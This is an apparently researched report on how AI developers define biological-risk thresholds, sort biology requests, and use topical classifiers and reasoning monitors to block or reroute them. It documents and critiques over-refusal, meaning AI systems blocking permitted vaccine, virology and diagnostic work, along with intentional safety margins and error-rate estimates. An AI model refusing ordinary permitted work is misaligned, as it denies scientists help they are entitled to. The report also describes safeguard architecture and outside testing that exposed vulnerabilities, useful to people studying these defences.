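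The idea has some appeal for researchers, because a laboratory could plan ahead if a company published the point at which it would start restricting, say, molecular design. But each new level would need its own definition and tests, and Anthropic has struggled to word even one upper threshold. It states in its policy that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic does accept that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds might make sense for AI systems that automate AI research, and it is not obvious why biology should be different.

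The thresholds describe what people could do in the world, but the tests measure something narrower. Companies therefore have to decide which scores count as alarming, and they choose different ones. On the virology troubleshooting test, Anthropic takes note when a model matches the average expert's score of about 22%. OpenAI's bar is 31%, roughly the score of an expert in the top fifth.

The gap is wider for AAV shells. Anthropic's threshold is the performance of ESM-2, a freely available AI model trained on protein sequences, and all the Claude models it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards have exceeded it. OpenAI's threshold is a correlation of 0.600, more than twice the 0.288 that ESM-2 achieves in OpenAI's version of the test, and no GPT-5.6 model reaches it. The two versions give models different data and use different scoring, so the scores are not comparable. Still, the different thresholds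 are much of the reason Anthropic's recent models pass its test while OpenAI's models fail a similar one.

Test conditions also affect the results. One of Anthropic's tests compares models with 57 people from the US biotechnology labour market at designing RNA sequences. The people had two to three hours. The models had two hours of computing time and a limit of one million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The comparison is uneven because a million tokens cost far less than a few hours of a specialist's time, and an attacker with money would use more. Mythos 5 did better on nearly every measure when Anthropic gave it more time, twice the tokens and reports from earlier attempts. The shorter runs therefore probably understate what the model can do. OpenAI likewise describes its own evaluations as a lower bound on what its models can do.

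As models do well on the automated tests, the decision rests increasingly on the opinions of small expert panels. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. With so few experts, replacing one could change the overall result. Anthropic also gathered less evidence for this model than for Mythos 5, which it had tested in two uplift trials and with an outside panel from Deloitte. Its policy lets it skip the most laborious studies when a model does not advance the frontier.

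Mythos 5.1 very probably falls short of CB-2 as Anthropic now defines it. The biologists who assessed both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5, and when Anthropic's own science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with it, their plans were only marginally feasible. Outside specialists helped to run and grade the crop exercise, but the judgement is weaker because Anthropic has not published an independent group's verdict on whether the model crossed the chemical and biological thresholds. The lack of a published independent verdict matters more as the models approach those thresholds.

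OpenAI did somewhat better on this point with GPT-5.6. SecureBio tested early versions of the flagship model with the biological filters switched off and concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. SecureBio also found important limitations in the model's judgement. OpenAI still decided for itself which level the model had reached.

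More outside review would not necessarily reduce restrictions, because reviewers looking for danger will sometimes find it, and neither company asks them whether its safeguards block too much.

### What European and US rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists CBRN attacks and accidents among the risks that every signatory must assess. The definition includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the harm they could do, so it covers both novices and experts. Signatories set their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. The code suggests safeguards such as filtering training data, screening requests and answers, training models to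 refuse, and limiting access to vetted users.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act's definition of that risk includes expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon. Anthropic covers both the Act and the EU code in a separate compliance document, which uses the same CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. That document counts more than 50 deaths in a single incident, or a billion dollars of damage, as catastrophic. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses the word only for far larger events, such as threats to human existence.

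Federal guidance is looser. In January 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a second draft of its voluntary guidelines on misuse of powerful AI models, with an appendix on chemical and biological risks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for biological and other security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, but it cannot order a company to restrict a topic.

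None of these texts lists the biology questions a model should decline or limits refusals of legitimate ones. A developer that blocked every biology question would satisfy all their provisions on biological misuse, so the pressure to block less has to come from customers and competitors.

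## How published policies sort biological requests

A capability threshold determines when a developer adds safeguards, but a biologist also wants to know which questions those safeguards will block. Developers usually explain this in a sentence or two in system cards, help pages and usage policies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) has some of the most detailed definitions. OpenAI published it with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code on its own.

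### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI began with a threat model, which it refined with outside specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology. They mapped the steps an attacker would take to turn a known virus into a weapon and picked out the critical ones. A step counted as critical if failing at it would badly delay or deter the attacker, several kinds of attacker would have to take it, and AI would be central to completing it. OpenAI used this work to develop a taxonomy of biological content, and has published the three categories it considers most important.

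| Category | What it covers | Ordinary users get | Vetted users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real weapons processes and "unlikely to have any legitimate use" | A refusal | A refusal |
| High-risk dual use | "Meaningfully uplifting assistance" with designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent | General information | Detailed help |
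| Low-risk dual use | "General scientific explanations and conceptual overviews" | An answer | An answer |

OpenAI's high-risk category expressly includes work on vaccines, drugs and other treatments, so when a vaccine scientist gets only a general answer, the policy is being applied as written. The US government's 2024 research policy, by contrast, listed vaccine production among the work typically outside its stricter category. But that policy applied to federally funded scientists, whose employers and projects the government already knew, while OpenAI usually doesn't know who its users are.

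Whether help is "meaningfully uplifting" depends on what the person could find elsewhere, and OpenAI's definition gives no figure for how much is meaningful. The closest the system card comes to one is a test of the finished product with its safeguards. Contractors with technical training outside biology took one-hour quizzes on producing two hazardous agents, one quiz with search engines and the other with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI chose in advance to look for a large effect, a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, and found no sign of one. Average scores were 45% without ChatGPT agent and 51% with it on one subject, and 38% and 37% on the other. The result is somewhat reassuring about the product, but a biologist can't use it to work out how much help a single answer may give before OpenAI considers it meaningful.

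The definitions also depend on whether someone could act on the answer. OpenAI trains the model never to give "detailed actionable assistance" on dual-use topics. Content counts as low-risk only if it does not directly equip anyone to run laboratory experiments, do research on a computer or obtain materials. An explanation of why a virus needs a host cell easily meets this standard, but a protocol that a technician could follow to grow the virus does not.

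Because these tests concern the answer, the same question can lead to a permitted or a prohibited response. OpenAI argued in the GPT-5 system card that a simple choice between answering and refusing is "especially ill-suited" to fields such as biology, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. It trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as the policy permits, an approach it calls safe-completions. A general answer works well for a student but is less useful to a virologist, who already knows it.

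The published definitions leave much unclear. Step-by-step help with purifying a harmless enzyme is too practical to count as a conceptual overview, but the high-risk definition does not cover it either, because enzymes do not replicate. Baker's yeast does replicate, and the wording does not exclude it, although OpenAI presumably does not want to restrict brewing. Toxins do not replicate, but one of OpenAI's two quizzes was about a toxin, so they probably appear in a part of the taxonomy that OpenAI has not published.

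OpenAI acknowledges "Policy Gray Areas", where its boundaries will sometimes conflict with an expert's assessment because experts don't fully agree about dual-use technologies. Such conflicts arose during testing. Sixteen people with relevant PhDs tried to get dangerous content out of the agent, and fewer than one in ten of their submissions scored above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of these, the company either fixed the problem or decided, on manual review, that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't report how many it allowed. The testers also flagged 25 cases in which the model seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology.

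OpenAI considers over-refusal the more likely mistake because its policy errs on the side of caution. It had explained this caution a month earlier in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, saying that it did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

### How Anthropic's category widened

Anthropic started with a much smaller category. When it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, it described them as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks in developing CBRN weapons. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses rather than block all of them.

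Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for software developers, is more specific. Anthropic intended the filters to prevent "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows", not to block general scientific discussion, educational content or commonly available information. Anthropic's category depends on a weapon as the end product, whereas OpenAI's high-risk category depends on a replicating organism. A drug company that wants detailed help with growing a virus falls inside OpenAI's category and, on this description, should fall outside Anthropic's. But Anthropic also warned of false positives and advised developers to avoid biology if their application didn't need it.

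In its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons questions was enough, so it abandoned that approach for its strongest models. It was worried about well-resourced malicious actors seeking help with very risky research, and models had become better at real scientific tasks. For example, the new models passed the AAV shell test although Anthropic had not trained them for it.

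WDBO, a Florida news station, quotes a later misuse report in which Anthropic says its newer safeguards restrict "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries".

| Period | Models | Anthropic's description of what it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | "a narrow category of harmful content" |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 at launch | "most requests related to biology and chemistry" |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | "dual-use research biology capabilities" |
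| Late 2026 | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | "a large fraction" of dual-use queries, "such as virology, toxicology, drug design, and molecular design" |

The September phrase comes from Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models. The latest wording is from a help page where Anthropic also advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research and drug development.

That advice is clear enough for a drug company choosing a model. The list of subjects is harder to use because it names whole fields. Virology includes tracking an outbreak, testing disinfectants and teaching undergraduates, as well as altering viruses. The words "such as" leave the list open, and "a large fraction" means that some dual-use questions get through, but the text doesn't indicate which. The 2024 US policy separated surveillance and vaccine production from the experiments that worried its drafters, whereas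 Anthropic's published text has no comparable list of exempt research.

According to the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic kept the narrow ASL-3 classifiers on Fable 5 and added broader ones that trigger on topics. The ASL-3 classifiers block content outright. If a question triggers only the biology topic classifier, the Claude apps send it to an Opus model and tell the user. Opus can answer unless its own ASL-3 classifiers block the content.

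Anthropic's wide category therefore mostly determines which model answers, while OpenAI's high-risk category limits how much detail the answer may contain. A scientist with a routine laboratory problem may well find Anthropic's approach less of a nuisance, since a slightly weaker model can still give a complete answer. Neither approach does much for a scientist who needs the strongest model's design skills. People who use Fable through another company's software may be worse off, because Anthropic's basic programming interface blocks the request by default and leaves the developer to set up a fallback.

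### Rules in ordinary language

The published descriptions are summaries. The working rules for Anthropic's classifiers are in what the company calls a constitution, which it describes as rules for telling safeguarded content from allowed content. This is separate from the better-known constitution that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. When Anthropic introduced the method in early 2025, it gave the example that the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

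A constitution states what is permissible as well as what is forbidden, so the company can write an exemption when it finds that the classifier is blocking something harmless. Regulators do the same when they exclude a vaccine strain from the select agent rules. But a classifier, rather than an official, applies the constitution to each case. It learns from examples based on the rules, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) warns that it may misinterpret the rules. The document sorts safeguards into types, such as monitoring and access control, but has no common list of restricted biology. The forum, whose members include the main US developers, left each company to define what to restrict.

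Another advantage of rules in plain English is that biologists can read them and object. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment when it rewrote the Fable 5 constitution in August 2026. It then named some of the uses it wanted to allow: interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms, learning biology and supporting healthcare professionals in clinical work.

Anthropic's diagram divides content into four bands. The classifier blocks clearly harmful content, dual-use content and a safety margin, and allows clearly benign content. The diagram shows only the order of the bands, so a biologist with a particular question would still have to guess which one it falls into. OpenAI's published categories have no separate safety margin, although a policy that errs on the conservative side probably has much the same effect.

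### Usage policies and general hazard lists

Usage policies, the rules AI companies set for customers, cover biology only briefly. OpenAI's policy, revised in October 2025, prohibits developing, procuring or using weapons, including chemical and biological ones. Anthropic and xAI also forbid customers to develop biological weapons. Meta's policy for its Llama models cites laws, including the US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act. Google's December 2024 generative AI policy relies on a broader ban on dangerous or illegal activities. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

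None of these bans covers ordinary vaccine work. A vaccine scientist whose question Fable 5.2 hands to Opus has not broken Anthropic's usage policy and is not being accused of breaking it. A company can enforce the narrow ban in its contract after it has seen what a customer was doing, but the broad filter in the product has to act within seconds on much less information.

General-purpose safety schemes are about as brief. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, launched AILuminate in 2024 to test chatbots against 12 kinds of hazard. One, indiscriminate weapons, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. Llama Guard, Meta's openly downloadable classifier, has used a version of the MLCommons categories since its second release, in April 2024. It flags responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse the creation of indiscriminate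 weapons".

These schemes give biology no category of its own, which is understandable because they also have to cover fraud, hate speech, self-harm and much else. But they also have no dual-use tier, so a developer who relies on the standard categories must treat a detailed virology answer as either help with a weapon or ordinary content. The word "enable" makes this harder, because a manufacturing protocol for a live vaccine could enable someone to cause harm even though neither the request nor the answer was about a weapon. Meta lets developers substitute their own categories, so a biotechnology company could write finer ones.

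### What the schemes take into account

The published texts sort requests in up to six ways. Two of them, level of detail and stage of work, are easy to confuse. Level of detail is how much an answer contains, and stage of work is what the user is trying to do, from learning a concept to running an experiment or making a product. For example, a long technical history of a licensed vaccine is very detailed, but its reader may only be studying.

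| | Organism | Activity | Level of detail | Stage of work | Stated purpose | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's taxonomy | Any self-replicating agent | Five named activities | Central | Explaining or doing | No | Vetted or flagged |
| Anthropic's 2025 category | No | Weapons-related tasks | General discussion exempt | End-to-end workflows | No | Vetted |
| Anthropic's Fable category | No | Named research fields | No | Education or professional research | No | Vetted |
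| Usage policies | No | Mostly weapons development | Rarely | No | Google's exceptions | No |
| AILuminate and Llama Guard | No | Creating weapons | No | No | No | No |

"No" here means that the published wording does not mention the factor. The companies may well use it internally.

None of these definitions names a pathogen, which is surprising because much of biosecurity law consists of lists of organisms. One possible explanation is that such a list would sort text poorly, since most writing about a notorious virus is history, medicine or news. Another is that companies may not want to publish the names they watch for. The published policies are consistent with both explanations.

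No scheme gives much weight to a user's stated purpose, because anyone can claim to be developing a vaccine. xAI did give intent some role. Its August 2025 model card for Grok 4 described a general policy of refusing requests that show a clear intent to break the law. That policy catches people who state their plans, and xAI added separate filters for biological and chemical weapons. Even a long investigation may not reveal a user's purpose. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a case in which Anthropic was worried by gain-of-function research at a military institution. After investigating, the company still did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. A classifier that reads a single question, without the company's access to the account, is very unlikely to determine the user's purpose.

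Who the user is matters far more, because a developer can check it. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow vetted users more than they allow the public, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. OpenAI has also begun to tighten limits for some users, training GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, to be able to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people asking the same model the same question can now face different limits, so a colleague's success with a question is no longer reliable evidence that the policy allows it.

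### Three requests about a vaccine

The measles vaccine is a convenient example because it contains a live but weakened virus. A student might ask how the vaccine works, a public health officer might want a summary of published research on it, and a company developing a new version might ask for detailed professional help.

| | How the vaccine works | Summary of published research | Professional development help |
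|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's taxonomy | Allowed | Allowed if general, otherwise open | General answer only, unless vetted |
| Anthropic's 2025 category | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, but open |
| Anthropic's Fable category | Probably allowed | Open | Probably goes to Opus, unless vetted |
| Usage policies | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AILuminate and Llama Guard | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

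The student's question is easy to classify. It asks for a conceptual overview, which OpenAI places in its low-risk category, and Anthropic says it wants Fable to help people learn biology. The only doubt is whether the question falls inside Fable's safety margin, which seems unlikely after the August update.

The summary is harder to classify than it looks, because a faithful summary of a laboratory study might include some of its methods. Under Anthropic's 2025 description, the common availability of the information counted in the summary's favour. OpenAI's published categories have no such exemption. OpenAI tests whether the help is meaningfully uplifting, and a model that gathers scattered methods into one clear account may give uplift even if every sentence is already in print. A summary of how well the vaccine protected children in different countries should raise no difficulty, but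 one comparing how laboratories grew the virus might.

Nothing published establishes whether a public health officer's request for Fable to summarize vaccine trial papers counts as dual-use. Anthropic wants to allow educational and clinical questions, but it also says that Fable's classifier catches a large fraction of dual-use queries in virology. The officer is doing neither coursework nor drug development, and the classification might depend on which papers the officer picks.

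The policies differ most on the company's request. OpenAI names vaccines in its high-risk category, so the company would get only general information unless OpenAI had approved it for detailed answers. The weaponization category would apply even with that approval. Fable would probably pass the request to Opus, since Anthropic says Fable isn't suitable for professional research. A vetted company could instead use Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. Under the 2025 category, the request should have been allowed because it involved no weapon, but Anthropic never stated this in a published rule.

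The answer could also depend on the type of vaccine. OpenAI's definition requires a self-replicating agent, which a live measles vaccine contains and an mRNA vaccine does not, but the definition also mentions vaccines in general. A company working on an mRNA vaccine could use the public text to argue that its questions fall outside the high-risk category, and OpenAI could use the same text to reply that its policy is conservative.

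Outside testers face the same uncertainty. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an evaluation, BioTIER, that sorts its prompts into benign, dual-use and high-risk sets. Models should answer the benign prompts and refuse the high-risk ones, but dual-use requests such as the vaccine company's have no single right answer under this rule.

### Why the full rules stay private

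OpenAI keeps its complete safeguards report internal because parts of it could help attackers. Anthropic redacted the public version of its 2025 report to remove proprietary information, material that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses that might still change. The security reason is the strongest. An attacker could use a full list of restricted topics to identify the steps the company considers critical to making a weapon, and a full list of exemptions to work out how to disguise a request. The other two reasons protect the company more than the public, and readers can't tell from a redacted page which reason applies.

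Some evidence suggests that access to the rules helps people get past them. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, its policy text and the reasoning of its monitoring system. The institute found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI then patched. OpenAI says this access made vulnerabilities easier for the institute to find than they would be for malicious users. It is impossible to separate the effect of the policy text from that of the monitor's reasoning, which was probably more revealing. Still, the episode supports keeping the detailed rules from the public, and shows that a company can let an outside body read them.

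The institute was looking for ways around the safeguards. Judging whether the rules restrict too much biology is a separate task that would need different reviewers, including vaccine developers and clinical microbiologists. Anthropic's consultation on the Fable 5 constitution came closer to such a review, but the company chose the experts and has not published their comments.

Without the full text of the rules, outsiders cannot compare the companies properly. "Dual-use" may cover twice as much virology at one company as at another without any difference in the summaries. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a rewrite has narrowed the rules or the classifier has become better at following them. When a classifier blocks a request, developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface do get a reason for the refusal with a structured category, but this identifies only the general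 subject, which a biologist would already know.

The most serious gap is in identifying mistakes, because nobody can measure over-refusal without knowing what the policy meant to allow. A biologist who collects a hundred blocked questions can show that they were reasonable, but not how many the developer blocked by accident. Researchers who test these models have to write their own definitions of harmless and hazardous biology, so when a model blocks a question they labelled harmless, the classifier may have made an error, or the developer may define those categories differently.

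## How a classifier turns categories into blocked requests

A written category takes effect only when software applies it to conversations, usually within seconds and at enormous volume. Having a capable AI model read every conversation closely would be slow and expensive, so OpenAI and Anthropic both run a cheap filter over all the traffic and reserve close reading for the conversations it flags. OpenAI has described its system in more detail and published some of its error rates.

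### Two filters in sequence

Suppose a scientist at a vaccine company asks ChatGPT agent why the cells used to grow a weakened virus keep dying. A fast topical classifier first checks whether the message is about biology, not whether it is dangerous, so it should also flag a pupil's question about photosynthesis. Flagged text goes to a reasoning monitor, a slower model that classifies which part of OpenAI's taxonomy, if any, the response falls into. That classification determines whether the user sees the response, so a general answer about the dying cells should get through, but a detailed one might not.

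OpenAI ran both filters on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. In each turn, they checked the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer, so a long literature search gives them many more chances to intervene than a single question does. The filters could even wrongly flag a scientist's search because of the methods section of a paper the agent opened.

OpenAI kept this design for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and said that the monitor restricts more than the model has learned to refuse. The extra restrictions cover help that could make dual-use laboratory work easier. OpenAI's examples are troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. If the vaccine scientist's virus is measles, which spreads through the air, the question about dying cells seems to fit the first example, in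 which case the monitor would block the answer even if the model didn't refuse.

The two larger GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. A false alarm here only delays a biologist's answer. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers alongside the older kind of topical filter, and sends text to the monitor if any of them flags it. Combining filters catches more biology than any one alone, but it also sends more harmless text for review.

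### Training a classifier from a constitution

A classifier learns where the boundary lies from examples, but real examples of restricted requests are rare, so Anthropic makes its own. Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, quotes the research paper that introduced the method, in which the constitution guides the creation of synthetic training examples. A Claude model writes questions and answers for each category, and Anthropic translates and rephrases them to add variety. The company then trains the classifier on these examples and on harmless questions written by a contractor, which are included to reduce over-refusal.

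For biologists, the permitted examples matter as much as the restricted ones. The classifier can learn not to block questions from diagnostic laboratories if Claude writes plenty of realistic ones. But if the invented questions read like textbook exercises, a real question full of abbreviations and instrument readings may not resemble anything Anthropic labelled harmless, and the classifier could block it even if the constitution clearly permits it.

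The method makes corrections fairly quick, because Anthropic can change a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting to collect real conversations. The paper presents this mainly as a way to adapt to new threats, but it works just as well for adding an exemption.

Anthropic has also adopted a two-stage design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more computation. The first stage checks for signs of restricted content, whereas OpenAI's topical classifier flags a whole subject.

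### What the user gets

| Outcome | How it comes about | What a wrong decision costs a biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The model answers and no filter blocks it | Nothing |
| High-level answer | The model leaves out practical detail, as its training requires | The detail, perhaps without any notice |
| Refusal by the model | The model declines in its own words | The answer |
| Provider-side refusal | A filter blocks the request or the response | The answer, sometimes after a wait |
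| Fallback | A filter sends the request to a less capable model | The difference in quality between the two models |

The safe-completions approach described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* makes over-refusal harder to count. A virologist who receives a bland overview may not realise that the model could have said more, and a company that counts only blocked messages will record the exchange as a success.

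Fallback has a different weakness. Fable 5's biology topic classifier can trigger it alone, whereas in OpenAI's system a judgement about the topic leads only to a second check. A mistake about the topic therefore matters more in Anthropic's system, although fallback is milder than a refusal.

Because the GPT-5.6 safeguards can hinder harmless users, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex let people retry a blocked cybersecurity prompt on a less capable model. This is similar to fallback in the Claude apps, except that the Claude apps switch models automatically, while OpenAI leaves the choice to the user. OpenAI describes the option only in connection with cybersecurity, so it may not be available to a blocked biologist.

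### OpenAI's published error rates

A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the system acts. OpenAI set the cut-off for ChatGPT agent's topical classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content. The resulting figures, from July 2025, are a useful first public benchmark.

| | What it separates | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
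| Topical classifier | Biology from everything else | Examples resembling real traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Restricted biology from other biology | Deliberately hard cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The monitor's false positives affect users more directly than the topical classifier's. About 26% of what the topical classifier flagged was not biology, but the only direct result was more text for the monitor to process. About 35% of what the monitor flagged was biology that the policy allowed, and in the live product a flag from the monitor blocks the answer.

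OpenAI built the monitor's test from borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use, and from examples that an earlier version of the monitor had got wrong. Biology experts labelled them by hand. In real traffic, the share of OpenAI's biology blocks that are mistakes could be lower than the third found in this test, because ordinary biology questions are much easier to classify. It could also be higher, because restricted requests are far rarer in real traffic than in the test.

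The published recall and precision allow a rough estimate of how often the monitor wrongly flagged permitted work near the boundary. The estimate depends on what share of the test cases were restricted, which OpenAI does not give. If half were restricted, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the permitted cases; if a fifth were, about 11%. Either rate would be a serious nuisance for a scientist whose ordinary work resembles those cases.

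OpenAI says it accepts these errors because it puts safety first "by optimizing for high recall". It acknowledges that the safeguards "will sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product". Prioritizing recall is reasonable if a missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, but that doesn't settle how many safe uses the company should be prepared to lose.

More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6's filters together caught 94.8% of restricted biology in a test that mixed borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, because the test cases differ and the older figures describe each filter separately. OpenAI gave no precision with this figure, so it is unclear whether the filters now block more or less harmless work. The whole system had higher recall than its checks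 on prompts or responses alone, as expected when either check can catch a problem. But a permitted exchange also has two chances of being wrongly blocked, because either check can make a mistake.

### Anthropic's refusal rates in general traffic

Anthropic has mostly reported its classifiers' overall refusal rates. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype with high over-refusal and an updated version that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The sample contained 5,000 conversations, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*, so the increase amounted to 19 refusals. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

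A non-significant result in a sample of that size gives biologists little reassurance. If 1% of conversations concerned biology, the sample would have contained only about 50 biology conversations, and the classifier could have wrongly blocked many of them without much effect on the total.

Anthropic's later accounts describe the same number differently. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents it as the refusal rate on production traffic, meaning real use of the product. The researchers also write that this rate and a roughly 23% increase in computation made the system less practical to deploy. Their January 2026 version refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

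The refusal rate was already low and fell sharply, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but an average over all traffic is a poor guide to the rate for any one profession. Suppose 10,000 out of a million conversations concern biology. A refusal rate of 0.05% produces 500 refusals. If all 500 fall on the biology conversations, the refusal rate for biology is 5%, 100 times the overall rate. If they all fall on 2,000 conversations with professional biologists, the rate for that group is 25%. At the older rate of 0.38%, there would be 3,800 refusals, which would be 38% of the biology conversations if all of them fell there.

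These are upper limits, because the classifiers also cover non-biological weapons and some of the refusals would be correct. Still, most conversations with a chatbot are about things like email and homework, which a weapons classifier has little reason to block. The refusals are therefore bound to be concentrated in other subjects, and biology is an obvious one.

The 0.05% figure also predates Fable 5's broader biology filters and includes refusals but not fallbacks, so it is a poor guide to what a biologist would experience with Anthropic's newest models.

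### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision falls as restricted requests become rarer. In a second hypothetical example, only 100 of 100,000 requests are restricted. The classifier has a recall of 84%, close to that of OpenAI's 2025 monitor, and wrongly flags 1% of permitted requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Permitted | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
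| Total | 1,083 | 98,917 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,083 requests the classifier flags, 84 violate the policy, a precision of about 8%. The other 999 are for work the policy allows, although the classifier leaves 99% of allowed requests unflagged.

Even if the classifier caught all 100 restricted requests, its precision would rise only to about 9%. The false-positive rate matters much more. To reach the 65% precision of OpenAI's hard test with recall still at 84%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 46 permitted requests instead of 999, or roughly one in 2,200.

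A flag alone is therefore weak evidence about the person who triggered it. How weak depends on how rare restricted requests are, and the figure of 100 in 100,000 is only an assumption.

A two-stage design makes fewer mistakes in total, but almost all of the reasoning monitor's wrong blocks fall on conversations about biology. The topical classifier sets aside most conversations on other subjects, such as tax law, so the monitor can wrongly block only the few that the classifier lets through by mistake.

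### The safety margin

Some blocks of harmless work are intentional. A classifier is least certain near the boundary of a restricted category, where a small error can let through something dangerous. A safety margin such as Fable 5's guards against this by also blocking some requests on the harmless side of the boundary.

A careful developer might knowingly block requests that are probably harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that it considers missing a restricted request 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. It then minimizes total expected harm by blocking every request with more than a 1% chance of being restricted. About 99 in 100 of the requests just above that threshold are harmless, but by the developer's own weighting, missing the one restricted request would be worse than blocking the other 99.

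The argument is sound, but its result depends on the ratio. Someone who thought missing a harmful request was only nine times as bad as blocking a legitimate one would set the line at 10%, and much of the margin would disappear. Most of the scientists who lose answers have no say in the choice. The ratio should also vary with how much harm a wrong block does. Fallback reduces that harm, so a developer that uses it can justify a wider margin than one that refuses outright. That helps explain why Anthropic was willing to launch Fable 5 with so many false positives.

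A developer can create a margin by writing broad rules, so that the training examples label some harmless content as blocked, or by keeping the rules narrow and choosing a cautious cut-off for the score. A broad rule has a stable meaning that experts can read and dispute. With a cautious cut-off, the margin consists of whatever content the classifier can't clearly sort as harmful or harmless, and that content can change when the developer retrains the classifier.

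The margin also makes a published precision figure hard to interpret without knowing how the developer's testers labelled the questions inside it. Blocking these questions is not strictly over-refusal, because the developer meant to block them. But each block lowers the measured precision if the testers labelled the question as permitted, and raises it if they labelled it as content to block.

More accurate classifiers should allow narrower margins, since the margin exists largely to compensate for uncertainty. But a company could instead keep the same margin and use the added accuracy to catch more restricted requests.

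### Why vocabulary burdens specialists

A parent might ask whether a child with measles can go to school, and a virologist might ask why a measles culture has a low titre (concentration of virus). Both questions may be harmless, but the virologist's uses technical words that also appear in restricted requests. A classifier that relied heavily on such words would allow the parent's question and block the virologist's.

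If most of a classifier's restricted training examples are technical and most of its harmless ones are everyday conversation, technical language becomes a good predictor of the label. The classifier can then score well on general traffic without learning what makes a request dangerous. It needs harmless examples that are as technical as the restricted ones, but these are harder for people without specialist training to write or check.

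Specialists can't easily avoid the problem by rephrasing, because they need the precise wording that looks suspicious to get a useful answer. A microbiologist who replaces the name of an organism with "a germ" will get a worse answer, since the right advice depends on the organism.

They also ask more of these questions. If each question had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, a scientist who asked 20 in a day would have a 64% chance of at least one wrong block. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same terms recur in a person's work. One scientist may be blocked constantly while a colleague in the next laboratory never is, so an average error rate would not reflect either scientist's experience.

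In principle, the reasoning monitor should correct for this, because it can consider what an answer would enable someone to do. The 2025 precision figure suggests that it had trouble doing so close to the boundary. The main model's refusals have improved a good deal since then. OpenAI tests its models, without the surrounding filters, on low-risk requests that involve advanced biology. The scores below come from the GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

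| Model | Benign requests it did not over-refuse |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% |

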